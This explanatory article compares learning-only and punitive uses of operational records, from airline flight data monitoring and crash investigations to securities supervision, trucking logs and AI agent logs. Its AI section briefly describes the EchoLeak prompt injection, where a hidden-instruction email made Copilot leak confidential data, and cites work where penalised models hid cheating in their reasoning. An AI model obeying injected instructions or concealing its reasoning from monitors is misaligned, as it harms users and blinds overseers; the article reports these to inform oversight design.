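# Using recorded operational data for discipline or for learning: from flight data to AI agent logs

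## What operational records contain and who wants to use them

An operational record documents how people or machines actually carried out a piece of work, such as the speeds an aircraft stores in flight, a driver's logbook, or a report in which a mechanic admits a mistake. Organisations can search these records for hazards and then change procedures, training or equipment, which is learning use, or rely on them to discipline a worker or penalise an organisation, which is punitive use. Many organisations want both, but there is a long-standing concern that people who expect punishment will stop producing honest records, leaving little to learn from. Airlines have argued over this for decades, and companies that deploy AI agents, whose logs can show what the software did and who approved it, now face a similar argument.

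### One landing, two questions

On 5 March 2000 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 from Las Vegas touched down at Burbank, California, at about 182 knots, 44 knots above the reference speed for that landing. It ran off the end of the runway, broke through a blast fence and the airport wall, and stopped on a city street near a gas station. Two of the 142 people aboard suffered serious injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had the flight data recorder, the cockpit voice recorder and radar tracks to work from.

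A safety analyst asks why the aircraft was flying at that speed. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Brief* (2002) traces part of the reason to an air traffic controller, who had told the crew to hold at least 230 knots and kept the restriction on after traffic no longer required it. This left the captain about 37 seconds less to slow down. The controller also turned the aircraft towards the runway only about 8 nautical miles out. Investigators looked at 16 other flights arriving from the same side and found that 12 had joined the final approach between 9 and 15 miles out. The 737 descended at an angle of about 7 degrees, where 3 is typical. The board concluded that the controller had left the crew no safe option except a go-around (breaking off the landing and trying again). The crew landed anyway, with the ground-proximity alarm sounding, and the captain could not explain to investigators why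 he had not gone around. The board listed the probable cause as the crew's speed, steep descent and failure to go around, and the controller's positioning of the aircraft as a contributing factor.

A manager may look at the same touchdown speed to decide who was responsible, which takes much less evidence than explaining why the accident happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southwest Pilot Takes Full Blame for Accident at Burbank Airport* (2001), Southwest fired both pilots in August 2000. The board did not adopt its findings until nearly two years later. The newspaper does not give the airline's reasons, so the case does not prove that Southwest used recorder data to dismiss anyone. The touchdown speed and a crew roster were enough to identify who was responsible, but to explain why, investigators also needed the controller's interview, the tracks of other flights, the airline's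 manuals and candid accounts from the pilots. The voice recorder could establish that the first officer made none of the required altitude calls, but only he could add that he had been worried about the speed and had believed the captain was correcting it. Both men had a good deal to lose by talking, and the recorder caught the captain saying "there goes my career" in the wrecked aircraft.

### Three kinds of record

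How a threat of punishment affects a record ought to depend on how much control the recorded person has over it.

Some records are made automatically. Regulators require a crash-proof flight data recorder, and many airlines add a quick access recorder, which can handle over 2,000 measurements according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Airlines that practise flight data monitoring run software on data from ordinary flights to find exceedances, which are values outside a preset limit. One example in the guidance is a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach; the Burbank aircraft averaged 2,200. Pilots cannot leave an exceedance out of the data, but fear of discipline may change how they fly, for better or worse.

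A second crash suggests how disciplining pilots over recorded data might make flying less safe. In March 2007 a Garuda Indonesia 737 crossed the start of the runway at Yogyakarta 98 knots too fast, overran and burned, and 21 people died. *High, Hot and Fixated* (Lacagnina, 2008) reports that the airline afterwards assured its pilots it would not discipline them for going around from an unsafe approach. The article doesn't suggest that this captain feared discipline; he told investigators he was "focused on landing the aircraft". But the airline presumably thought the assurance was worth giving. A go-around shows up in flight data as plainly as a fast landing does, so a pilot who expects trouble for going around has a reason to continue an unsafe approach.

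People enter other records by hand, such as logbooks, ticked checklists and approval notes. A missing entry is conspicuous, so the person usually has to write something, but they choose what to write and when. Fear makes people more likely to write entries that look right. The Burbank first officer told investigators that he had not read out the final checklist, as Southwest's procedures required, and had checked the items by eye. On a paper form, his tick would have looked the same whether he had read the items out or checked them by eye. Similarly, a signature on an approval note is poor evidence that the signer looked at what they were approving.

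Other records are volunteered, chiefly safety reports in which someone who was involved in an error or hazard, or who witnessed it, describes what happened. The FAA's *AC 120 66C*, its guidance on airline reporting programmes, describes much of the resulting data as information that "would otherwise be unobtainable". If a pilot cleared to 23,000 feet descends to 22,000, the recorder captures the altitude, but a garbled radio call or broken headset may come to light only if the pilot reports it. Fear keeps people from reporting, and the missing reports are hard to detect because nobody knows how many there should have been.

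The pilots' union ALPA (Air Line Pilots Association, International) says this happened at PAL Airlines, a Canadian carrier. According to ALPA, most pilots there do not routinely file safety reports, and part of their fear comes from a sister company, where a vice president authorised a pilot's dismissal based on the pilot's own report. The mechanism is plausible, but ALPA made the allegation as one side in a contract dispute and gives no counts of reports before and after. If the allegation is true, pilots who stay silent are giving up legal protection, because filing a report normally shields them from fines and suspensions by the Canadian regulator.

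An individual pilot cannot edit flight data, but pilots bargaining together can try to stop an airline from collecting or using it at all. In the same dispute, PAL's pilot negotiators proposed to bar the company from starting a monitoring programme until the two sides had agreed its rules.

### Who wants the record, and what each can do with it

The employer usually holds the record and has the widest choice of what to do with it. It can rewrite a procedure, retrain a whole fleet or dismiss someone. Short of dismissal, it can also act against a pilot in ways that no disciplinary file would show. ALPA lists refusing to promote a first officer to captain, imposing non-standard training and disparaging a pilot to colleagues.

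Workers want to control how the record is used and to explain its context. In many flight data programmes they do both through a gatekeeper, usually a pilot chosen by the union, who is the only person able to link the data to a named crew. Workers may also need the record to defend themselves. Without radar tracks and recorded radio calls, the Burbank pilots would have had only their own testimony as evidence of the controller's part in the approach.

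The regulator values the data mostly for the patterns in it. The FAA receives de-identified data, from which the airline has removed details that reveal who was involved, and uses it to follow national trends and decide where to direct its attention. According to its guidance, pooled data has been more useful for finding the causes of systemic problems than detailed data from a single flight. A regulator can also fine people and suspend licences, but the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), a binding rule, bars the agency from using data from an approved monitoring programme in enforcement against the airline or its staff, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". An airline that runs a programme without FAA approval does not get this protection.

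Of the parties that want these records, only courts can imprison someone. Indonesian authorities arrested the Garuda captain on manslaughter charges. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations objected, arguing that investigators had never properly explained why he ignored the warnings and that a prosecution "may well foreclose further investigation for safety purposes". The captain was found guilty of negligently causing death and sentenced to two years in jail, but the ruling was overturned on appeal, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's page *Indonesia, March 2007*. The federation had an interest in the outcome, and its warning was a prediction. Still, a pilot who has seen a colleague arrested has an obvious reason to talk to a lawyer before talking to an investigator.

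The public, including passengers, bereaved families and the press, wants to know whether flying is safe and whether anyone will be held responsible for a crash. Its access depends on the record, even when the records come from the same aircraft. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information* (2003) protects information the agency receives from approved monitoring programmes against public disclosure. But after the Burbank accident, the NTSB put a cockpit voice transcript and a readout of the flight data in a public file, and newspapers reported the captain's remark about his career.

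### What an AI agent's log holds

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction by taking actions such as searching the web, buying things, and writing and running software. Most agents consist of a language model, the tools it can use, and ordinary code that connects them. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent, and the supervisor is the person responsible for watching, approving or stopping its actions.

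*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what a full log would contain. It would include the developer's and user's instructions, whatever the agent read, the actions it took through its tools, the results that came back, its final outputs and its reasoning text, which is the notes that many models produce before they act. These notes help investigators but can also mislead them, since they do not always match the process that produced the action. Punishment may also change what the notes contain. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

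Their example of why logs matter is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Public notices described the attack but did not establish whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had recognized them and complied anyway. The two failures need different fixes. Users and outside researchers usually lack the logs that would show which one occurred, and the logs may not be kept for long. As of 2025, the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers had agreements under which it kept none.

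Much of such a log describes people.

| Part of the log | Whom or what it mainly describes |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and permission settings | The developer or operator that configured the agent |
| Task requests | The user |
| Web pages, files and tool results | The agent's surroundings |
| Tool calls, outputs and reasoning text | The agent |
| Approvals, refusals and interruptions | The supervisor |
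| Times and user identifiers | Whoever was at work, human or agent |

The approval entries matter most for discipline. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a review of how companies manage the risks of agents, find that the major platforms are converging on a design in which the agent pauses before a consequential step and resumes only on "an explicit, recorded decision". According to Anthropic's documentation for monitoring its Claude agents, the record of each permission decision includes the time, the name of the tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and a code showing whether a setting or a person made the decision. Niemi, writing for the software vendor Elastic, adds that every event also includes the user's email address, but that one of these products, Claude Code, leaves out the user's prompts and the details of tool calls unless the customer switches them on. Logging in Claude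 Code is itself optional, and a customer who turns it on and changes nothing else gets a record that a named person accepted the use of a named tool at a certain second, but not the request that led to it or the command the person accepted.

If such a log shows a supervisor accepting forty requests in ten minutes, a manager may see negligence, while an analyst may see an agent that asks too often. People who face constant prompts come to approve them without reading, which Bengio and colleagues call approval fatigue. A high rate of automatic approval is not a reliable sign of neglect either. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions through automatically and also interrupted the agent more often.

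An approval entry in an AI agent's log resembles flight data because a machine records the time and the name. But like a signature on a form, the click doesn't prove that the person checked what they approved. Unlike an airliner's crash recorder, the whole log may also depend on a setting that the operator controls.

### Three positions and where they part

People who want records used only for learning think operators should use them to find hazards and should not punish anyone based on them, except for crimes and deliberate harm. They think honest information prevents more accidents than penalties based on it would.

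Those who favour enforcement believe that records exist so that employers and regulators can check whether people did their duty, and that people neglect their duties when they face no consequences. They especially value automatic records because these do not depend on the cooperation of the person they describe.

Supporters of an approach known as just culture would judge people by their conduct, punishing recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest errors. They accept a mixed-use regime, in which the same records may be used for both learning and punishment within stated limits, as long as someone both sides trust sorts the cases.

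Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether punishment reduces reporting. The case for using records only for learning depends heavily on the claim that it does. A supporter of enforcement can concede this for volunteered reports and reply that machine records will fill the gap. That reply works only if automatic recording prevents evasion, and there is some reason to doubt that it does, because a supervisor can click "accept" without reading.

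It is also unclear whether enforcement improves conduct. The threat of losing their jobs did not stop the Burbank and Yogyakarta captains from landing, but two crashes can't show how many bad landings the same threat prevented. Finally, promises of protection may not hold. PAL's management offered its pilots contract language that, according to ALPA, said little more than that the monitoring programme would be non-punitive. The pilots wanted the safeguards spelled out. Even a detailed promise binds only the party that makes it. The FAA's 2001 rule, for example, restrains the FAA but not employers or prosecutors.

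## The case for learning only: airline flight data monitoring

The case for using flight data only to learn starts from the claim that pilots rarely intend the errors the data reveals. A penalty can discourage a decision, but it does much less to prevent an error the pilot doesn't notice. For example, pilots extend the wing flaps to fly slowly, and each flap setting has a maximum speed. For many years pilots had to report any flight on which they exceeded it. In 1995 the FAA began a trial of flight data monitoring with four major American airlines, and the data indicated that pilots of one aircraft type were exceeding the limit more often than anyone had realised. In a rule it proposed in 2000, the FAA explained that crews can miss these moments because they are very brief and happen while the crew is busy preparing to land. Some pilots may have noticed and kept quiet, but a heavier penalty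 for not reporting could not have made the others report something they had missed.

Punishment can also fail to address the cause of a problem. At one airline, the engines on one type of aircraft kept running too hot. Flight data showed that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was not performing to the manufacturer's specification. The airline changed its procedure for setting take-off power and raised the fault with the manufacturer. Disciplining the pilots whose engines had overheated would not have stopped the overheating.

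Supporters of learning only also argue that punishment destroys the information that would prevent the next accident. The recorder runs whether or not the pilots are afraid, but the airline may lose the crew's explanation. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation that objected to the Garuda captain's prosecution, publishes a model contract for monitoring programmes, the *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023). The template says that flight data may not explain why something happened, and has a pilots' representative ask the crew. It warns that punitive management will "suppress honest and open reporting". The federation has an interest in arguing this, because it represents the people who would face the punishment. But it is easy to see why the Burbank first officer would not have volunteered his thoughts about the speed to a manager who was looking for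 someone to dismiss.

Critics of learning only can object that a captain who expects to be disciplined for a fast approach may start slowing down earlier. Supporters can answer that the captain would be in the crash too, and so already has a stronger reason to be careful than an employer could give, but may not know that the approaches are too fast. This answer is more convincing for obvious dangers than for small shortcuts, which almost never end in a crash.

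### From the recorder to a changed procedure

In the typical programme described in the FAA's 2004 guidance, mechanics collect the data by swapping a memory card or plugging in a reader, every 3 to 20 days depending on the equipment and the maintenance schedule. Some aircraft transmit the data wirelessly instead. At this stage the files still contain details that could identify the crew, and the people handling them may work for an outside maintenance company. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum's *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015) therefore advises airlines to set rules for raw data from the moment it leaves the aircraft. The forum is a voluntary industry group. Its guide quotes the rules of EASA, the European aviation regulator, at length but is not official EASA guidance.

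Software at the airline's safety office converts the data into readable values, hides the details that identify the crew and compares the flight with the airline's limits. An analyst then checks whether each exceedance is real, because a sensor may be faulty or the software may have misread what the aircraft was doing. For example, if a crew lines up with one runway and then sidesteps to land on a parallel one, the software can register a large deviation from the first runway's guidance beam, although the crew did nothing wrong.

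Airlines can set several levels for the same measurement. In the FAA's example, the software counts every bank steeper than 45 degrees so that analysts can follow the trend, while a bank of 60 degrees may lead the airline to contact the crew. The software can also take the same measurements on every flight, including uneventful ones, so that an analyst can tell whether one very fast landing was unusual or the whole fleet lands fast.

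A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots reviews the results, once a month in the FAA's model plan. If the figures don't explain an event, the gatekeeper may contact the crew, and nobody can start such an inquiry without the gatekeeper's agreement. Under the model plan, the airline has seven business days from receiving the data to check whether it is valid. The airline then permanently removes the identifying details, and nobody can contact the crew after that.

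The airline then changes its training or procedures, or asks a manufacturer to change the equipment, and keeps tracking the same measurement to see whether the change worked. EASA's guidance material, which the European forum quotes, suggests asking whether the airline has corrected a problem or "just relocated" it to another part of the system.

### An unstable approach, worked through

Pilots call an approach unstable if the aircraft is still too fast, too steep or not properly set up for landing when it is close to the ground. Monitoring software looks for several warning signs of this. The FAA's guidance gives sample definitions but leaves each airline to set most of the numbers to suit its aircraft and procedures.

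| What the software checks | When it flags the flight |
|---|---|
| Rate of descent on approach | Above 1,000 feet per minute |
| Landing gear and flaps | Not set for landing at 500 feet above the runway |
| Speed below 1,000 feet | Above the reference speed by more than the airline's chosen margin |
| Position relative to the glide path | Too high or too low by more than the airline's chosen amount |
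| Engine power | Below the airline's chosen level, under a height it also chooses |

Suppose a 737 passes 500 feet while descending at 1,300 feet per minute, with its flaps not yet extended to the landing setting. At that rate it is about 23 seconds from the runway. The software flags the descent rate and the flap setting. The analyst confirms that the sensors were working and then looks at other flights, for example by comparing the average maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet across airports and aircraft types.

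If every aircraft type descends steeply at this airport, the team has reason to look at how controllers direct traffic or at the design of the approach. If only the 737s do, their crews' training or the aircraft's equipment is a better place to start. NTSB investigators made a similar comparison after the Burbank accident, and a monitoring programme lets an airline do so before an accident.

If this flight stands out, the gatekeeper may phone the crew. The captain might explain that a controller kept them high, or that the first officer was new to the aircraft and slow with the flaps. The gatekeeper passes the explanation back without the crew's names. The two explanations call for different responses, but the recorded values would look the same.

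According to the FAA, the American trial showed that aircraft approaching major US cities were descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute at a height of 500 feet much more often than anyone had realised, and that unstable approaches were more common at particular airports. The FAA changed the instrument approach procedures at one airport and updated the approach equipment on one runway. Airlines had concentrated their training on instrument approaches, which pilots fly by following their instruments, but the data showed few problems with those. Visual approaches, in which pilots judge their path by looking outside, needed more attention.

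### What pilots and airlines agree to

An airline and its pilots usually settle the limits in writing. EASA's standard way for airlines to comply with the European monitoring rule is a procedure signed by management and the pilots' representatives. The procedure must cover eight items, from the programme's aim to how the airline publishes its findings. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum gives advice on each item, most of it close to IFALPA's template. The two differ on who can reveal a pilot's name and what may happen after that.

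The template commits the airline to using routine flight data to improve safety and describes the programme as "not a disciplinary or punitive tool". Any action should aim to prevent an event from recurring, for instance by changing a procedure or making pilots more aware of a problem. The European guide adds that airlines should not use the data to rank pilots, evaluate their performance or decide how their careers progress. If an airline kept to this, it would rule out some of the less visible penalties that ALPA lists, such as refusing to promote a first officer.

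Both documents restrict access to the data. Under the template, only the gatekeeper may see crew identities, and the gatekeeper may not also hold a management post that oversees pilots. The airline may give de-identified data to a manufacturer or regulator if it notifies the union, but it needs the union's agreement to share data that are useful only when linked to a specific flight. The European guide recommends giving access to as few people as possible and identifying them by position. It allows different arrangements, including one in which only the safety manager can see everything.

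When the team wants to hear from a crew, the interview is voluntary under the template, and a pilot may not be punished for declining. The interviewer writes a report for both the crew and the team. If the event should have led to a safety report and nobody filed one, the union may ask the pilot to file it late, and the airline must treat it as if it had arrived on time. The team can also ask a pilot to undertake training, but the training must not be an evaluation, so the pilot cannot fail it. The team should also keep count of calls from the union's gatekeepers, because too many would make each one less valuable.

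Retention periods vary. The template allows identifiable data to be kept only for the legal minimum or, where the law sets none, for a period the two sides agree on. Notes on interviews and training may stay in the monitoring database without names, but never in a pilot's personal file. The European guide suggests removing identities after six months, far longer than the seven business days in the FAA's model plan, and keeping the remaining data for five years. A longer period gives the airline time to notice that the same pilot keeps having trouble, but it also gives a hostile manager more identifiable data to search.

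The template treats identifying a crew to the airline as a last resort, after an interview and perhaps training have failed to settle the team's concern. Everyone on the team must agree, which gives the union a veto through the pilots' representatives, although the template says the union "will normally agree" in the interest of safety. The representative then gives the airline the crew's identity, tells the crew this has happened and advises them that they can bring union representatives to any interview.

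European airlines have wider grounds for doing this. EASA's procedure allows them to withdraw confidentiality for "gross negligence or significant continuing safety concern", under conditions that the agreement must define in advance. The forum's guide recommends involving pilots' representatives and looking for a common position. But it says their opinion should not bind management's decisions about how much safety risk to accept, provided management follows the agreed procedures. A union would have much less power under this arrangement than under the template.

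The guide describes software that tracks repeated events by giving each pilot a permanent code number. An analyst can see that one number keeps appearing beside unstable approaches without knowing whose it is. If the pattern clearly points to poor practice, the airline may identify the pilot through the gatekeeper or another agreed route and arrange a briefing or training. If that doesn't work, the confidential record goes to the manager in charge of crew training, who can take further measures. According to the guide, what looks like one pilot's weakness may come from a change in the airline's own training or procedures.

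Under the guide, a single grave event may justify disciplinary action in very rare cases of recklessness or gross negligence, and flight data may be part of the evidence. The template has no separate clause on grave events. It also does not specify what the airline may do after identifying the pilot, beyond the general promise that the programme is not for punishment.

The European arrangement is therefore already mixed-use, because it allows discipline in narrow circumstances. The FAA's model plan comes closer to learning only. Under it, the airline adopts a policy that no pilot "shall ever be subject to disciplinary or other pejorative action" based on the programme's data. Even the pilots' federation's template provides for holding people accountable if they misuse the data or breach confidentiality, and either side can then revoke the agreement.

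### The regulator's promise

An agreement between an airline and its pilots does not bind the government. In the 1990s this helped keep American airlines from starting monitoring programmes, even though they looked profitable. British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines had been analysing routine flight data for over 20 years by the time the FAA wrote its guidance.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the delay. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997) gives FAA estimates, in the dollars of the time, that a programme covering 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million, for a net gain of $892,000. Airlines in the FAA's trial reported savings from removing fewer engines, managing fuel better, doing fewer hard-landing inspections and paying lower insurance premiums.

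GAO attributed the hesitation to worries about data protection, which the FAA described in its 2000 proposal. Pilots feared punishment by their employers, and both pilots and airlines feared penalties from the FAA. They also worried that data held by the government would become public under the Freedom of Information Act, and that monitoring would expose them to more lawsuits. The FAA said it had no power to resolve the concerns about lawsuits or employers. Congress had already authorized it in 1996 to withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public, so the FAA mainly had to settle how it would use the data itself.

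Fear of penalties was probably not the only obstacle. An earlier GAO review examined a programme that encouraged airlines to disclose their own violations to the FAA. By September 1991, only 96 of the 3,031 eligible airlines had done so, in a total of 292 reports. Airlines doubted that this programme and a related self-audit programme were worth the cost. Protection from penalties may be necessary to get information, but airlines also have to believe that collecting it is worth the effort.

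The FAA first proposed to bar itself from using monitoring data in punitive cases but to allow its use in what it called remedial enforcement, for example where an airline was not properly qualified to operate. Most commenters wanted this exception removed. Airlines and pilots' unions had also said they would not continue to take part without protection in the regulations. The FAA removed the exception in its final rule of October 2001 (14 CFR 13.401), which does not distinguish between punitive and remedial enforcement.

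Any aircraft operator can receive the rule's protection, not only airlines. The rule covers data from individual aircraft in any electronic format, and statistics drawn from many flights. To get the necessary approval, an operator must submit a plan and follow it. The plan must describe how the operator will collect and analyse the data, correct safety problems, give the FAA summary statistics and tell the agency about each correction. The FAA does not require operators to hand over data from individual flights.

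Under these conditions, an airline can lose its protection if it collects the data but ignores the problems they reveal. The FAA may withdraw approval if an operator fails to make a necessary correction, allows a pattern of violations to continue after a warning, or wilfully breaks the rules. The operator can continue monitoring, but the FAA may use any data obtained after the withdrawal for enforcement.

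The exception for "criminal or deliberate acts" is hard to apply because the rule's definitions do not explain what counts as deliberate. The exception would plainly cover someone who crashes an aircraft on purpose. But a captain who continues an approach knowing it is too fast has also made a deliberate choice, even if the captain expects to land safely. If the exception covered every such choice, it would remove protection from many of the events that airlines most want to understand.

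In Europe, Regulation 965/2012, as the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum quotes it, requires commercial airlines to monitor aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kilograms, a threshold well below the maximum take-off mass of a Boeing 737. Monitoring is a condition of holding an operating certificate. The provision, ORO.AOC.130, also requires the system to be "non-punitive" and to contain adequate safeguards for the sources of the data. In the United States, monitoring is voluntary, and an airline that runs a programme can choose not to seek FAA approval.

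The European rule also requires the airline itself to be non-punitive, while American pilots depend on a contract or company policy for protection from their employer. The FAA's guidance does ask airlines without a pilots' union to include such a policy in the plan they submit, so the agency has some influence over employers.

American regulators needed the promise to get airlines and pilots to take part. European regulators could order airlines to monitor, but they still required the system to be non-punitive because, according to EASA's guidance material, trust between managers and crews is the foundation of a successful programme. This is some evidence that regulators see value in the promise beyond obtaining consent. However, it is only evidence of what they believed, and does not show that punishment would have made the programmes less effective.

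### How strong is the evidence on safety?

The best-supported claim is that monitoring finds hazards that airlines had missed. Besides the unstable approaches and the faulty autothrottle, the FAA credits the trial with locating defects in runway surfaces, one of which had gone uncorrected for a long time. Someone could confirm the runway defects by inspecting the surface, without relying on subtle statistics.

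The evidence that acting on the findings made flying safer is weaker. The FAA says that telling pilots about steep descents reduced them, and that one airline achieved "quantifiable improvements" in visual approaches after changing its training. It gives no figures for either, so readers can't tell how large the improvements were or how long they lasted. The FAA was also arguing for a rule to encourage monitoring, so it had a reason to choose successful examples.

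Even a clear fall in exceedances would need careful interpretation. An airline tends to act when a problem looks unusually bad, and an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one whatever the airline does. The FAA also warns that if an airline changes its definition of an exceedance, figures from before and after may no longer be comparable. Finally, a count of steep descents doesn't measure the accident rate, though fewer steep descents should mean fewer accidents.

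The evidence that monitoring prevents accidents is mostly testimony. GAO concluded that the early experience of American airlines, and the accounts of foreign ones, "attests to the potential" of monitoring to improve safety. The FAA's guidance reports that airlines with programmes agree that monitoring has prevented serious incidents and accidents. These airlines know their own operations well, but they can't observe the accidents that would have happened without monitoring. Comparing airlines with and without programmes would also have problems. According to the FAA, twelve American carriers had programmes in 2001, and nearly all of them were major airlines, which differ from smaller ones in many other ways that affect safety.

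None of this tests the central claim, that the programmes work because they are non-punitive. A recorder would reveal a rough runway or a faulty autothrottle under a punitive regime too, as long as pilots and airlines still allowed the programme to run. Isolating the effect of the promise not to punish would require comparing similar programmes with and without it. The American negotiations do support a narrower claim. Airlines and pilots threatened to stop taking part without protection, which would have ended the supply of data in a voluntary system. However, they were bargaining at the time, and the FAA never tested the threat.

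### Who still enforces the standards?

The main objection to using flight data only for learning is that it appears to let bad pilots off. If an airline has a recording of a dangerous approach but has promised not to act against the person who flew it, passengers may reasonably wonder who is enforcing the rules. Supporters reply that the promise covers only the recorded data, and that evidence from other sources can still be used against a pilot.

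Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators and on check flights. A pilot who fails can lose the right to fly passengers until they pass a later test. Keeping these tests separate from monitoring is one reason IFALPA's template says that training prompted by flight data must not be an evaluation. The pilot can practise a weak manoeuvre without risking their licence, and the next check flight will still show whether the practice worked.

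Regulators also carry out their own inspections. According to GAO, FAA flight standards and security staff conducted about 2 million inspections in fiscal years 1990 to 1996, and the results were an indirect measure of how well the industry complied with the rules. When the FAA issued its 2001 rule, it stressed that it could still penalise anything it learned from surveillance. If summary data from monitoring programmes showed steep approaches at one airport, inspectors could go there, observe later flights and act on any violations they saw. Monitoring data can therefore lead indirectly to punishment, but not for the flights that produced the data.

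Accidents and serious incidents fall under separate rules. In Europe, an airline must preserve the original recorder data for 60 days after an accident or a reportable incident. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum advises airlines to tell crews that safety investigators can also obtain monitoring data, regardless of the confidentiality agreement. The investigators look for causes, but after a crash it is also obvious who was flying, and the airline can discipline the pilots without waiting for the investigators' findings, as at Burbank.

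These channels answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Pilots usually know when an examiner or inspector is watching and can fly more carefully, while flight data cover ordinary flights with only the crew in the cockpit. A pilot could therefore pass every check and cut corners the rest of the time. The European system of code numbers would give the airline a way to notice. Under the FAA's model plan, which removes identities after seven business days, the airline might never learn that the same pilot had flown a series of bad approaches.

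## The case for enforcement: records that prove supervision took place

Supporters of enforcement would start with that last pilot, whose shortcuts the airline has recorded but promised not to punish. They can accept that penalties do little about errors nobody notices, but they worry more about duties people knowingly skip.

Supervision is easy to skip because checking someone else's work takes time every day, while neglecting it may cause no visible harm for years. If nobody can tell which managers check and which don't, the ones who don't will look more productive. A company under pressure to deliver may then reward them without deciding to give up supervision.

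American trucking provides some evidence of this kind of pressure. Federal rules limit how long truck drivers may work, but until December 2017 many of them recorded their hours on paper. The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* describes research by Jason Miller, Alex Scott and Brent Williams, which found that trucking companies drove more when the price of short-notice loads was high and less when it fell. More accurate electronic records limited their ability to do so. The legal limits had not changed with the price, so some of the extra driving was presumably illegal.

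The argument that pilots will be careful for their own sake is weaker in trucking. According to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), crashes involving trucks with trailers killed about 500 truck drivers a year between 2016 and 2021, and about 2,800 people in other vehicles. Someone who supervises an AI agent from a desk is usually in no physical danger. The people in danger, or their families, will want to know whether anyone was paying attention on the day of an accident, and de-identified trend data can't show that.

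Immunity can also protect people who are careless but mean no harm. The FAA's promise does not cover deliberate acts, but a supervisor who approves every request unread may never have deliberately chosen to let something bad happen. Under a similar promise, that supervisor would probably still be protected and keep their job.

Finally, proper supervision costs money. If customers and regulators can't tell which companies do it, a careful company has higher costs than its less careful competitors and gains no advantage. With records, it can prove what it does and demand the same proof from its rivals.

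Airlines can partly avoid this problem because examiners can watch pilots fly. An observer can see much less when a manager reads a list of trades or an engineer reads an agent's request, so a record may be the only evidence that either of them read it.

### How securities firms show that they supervised

Securities firms in the United States have to keep evidence that supervision took place. Most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, examines its members and penalises violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees FINRA.

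FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must have written procedures and assign each registered employee a supervisor. A qualified manager must review the firm's transactions and leave written evidence of the review. Firms must also review correspondence and internal messages, although they can concentrate on the riskier ones. The evidence of those reviews must identify the message, the reviewer, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under FINRA's notes to the rule, merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

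Suppose a firm's procedures require a manager to check every week for brokers who trade too often in customers' accounts to earn commission. An examiner can demand a year's records of those checks under Rule 8210, which obliges firms and their staff to hand over records and answer questions. If half the records are missing, FINRA can charge the firm with poor supervision even if no customer has lost money. If the records exist but the manager cleared an account with obviously excessive trading, the examiner can ask what the manager looked at. Penalties range from a censure or fine to a permanent ban from the industry.

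The same records can clear a supervisor. Under federal securities law, a supervisor has not failed in their duty if the firm had reasonable procedures for catching violations and the supervisor followed them with no reason to suspect a problem. Managers who do the checks therefore have a reason to record them accurately. This weakens the claim that punishment makes records less reliable, at least for people who do their jobs. The threat of punishment still gives everyone else a reason to fake records or avoid creating them, as traders have done by moving conversations to unrecorded messaging apps.

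FINRA has started to apply this approach to AI agents. In June 2024 it reminded firms that its rules cover AI tools as they do other technology. Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee the agent, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI more broadly, it describes practices such as keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

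These suggestions create no new legal duties, unlike the EU AI Act, which will require logging for high-risk systems. But the duty to supervise still applies when an agent takes over a broker's work. A firm whose agent placed unsuitable trades would struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable if it had no record of what the agent did or who approved it.

FINRA's rules show how an enforcement regime can work, but they are not a good test of whether it protects customers. Nearly all firms have been under the same duty for years, so there is little to compare them with. Trucking is a better test because the government began requiring electronic records on a known date, and some carriers already had them.

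### What a truck's logging device records

To prevent crashes caused by fatigue, US rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working window and also limit their weekly hours. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that fatigued drivers are involved in up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes.

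Truck drivers had kept logs by hand since 1938. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, first asked the government to replace them with automatic devices in the 1980s. The institute argued in *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016) that drivers could falsify paper logs to hide how long they had driven. Congress ordered a mandate in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, issued the final rule as *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). The rule took effect on 18 December 2017.

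Section 31137 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Electronic logging devices and brake maintenance regulations*, requires a device that records the driver's hours and the truck's location, identifies the driver and resists tampering. The device must also be synchronised with the engine or be able to recognise when someone is operating the truck. Drivers can no longer simply write down fewer hours than they drove, but they still have to enter what they were doing while the truck was parked.

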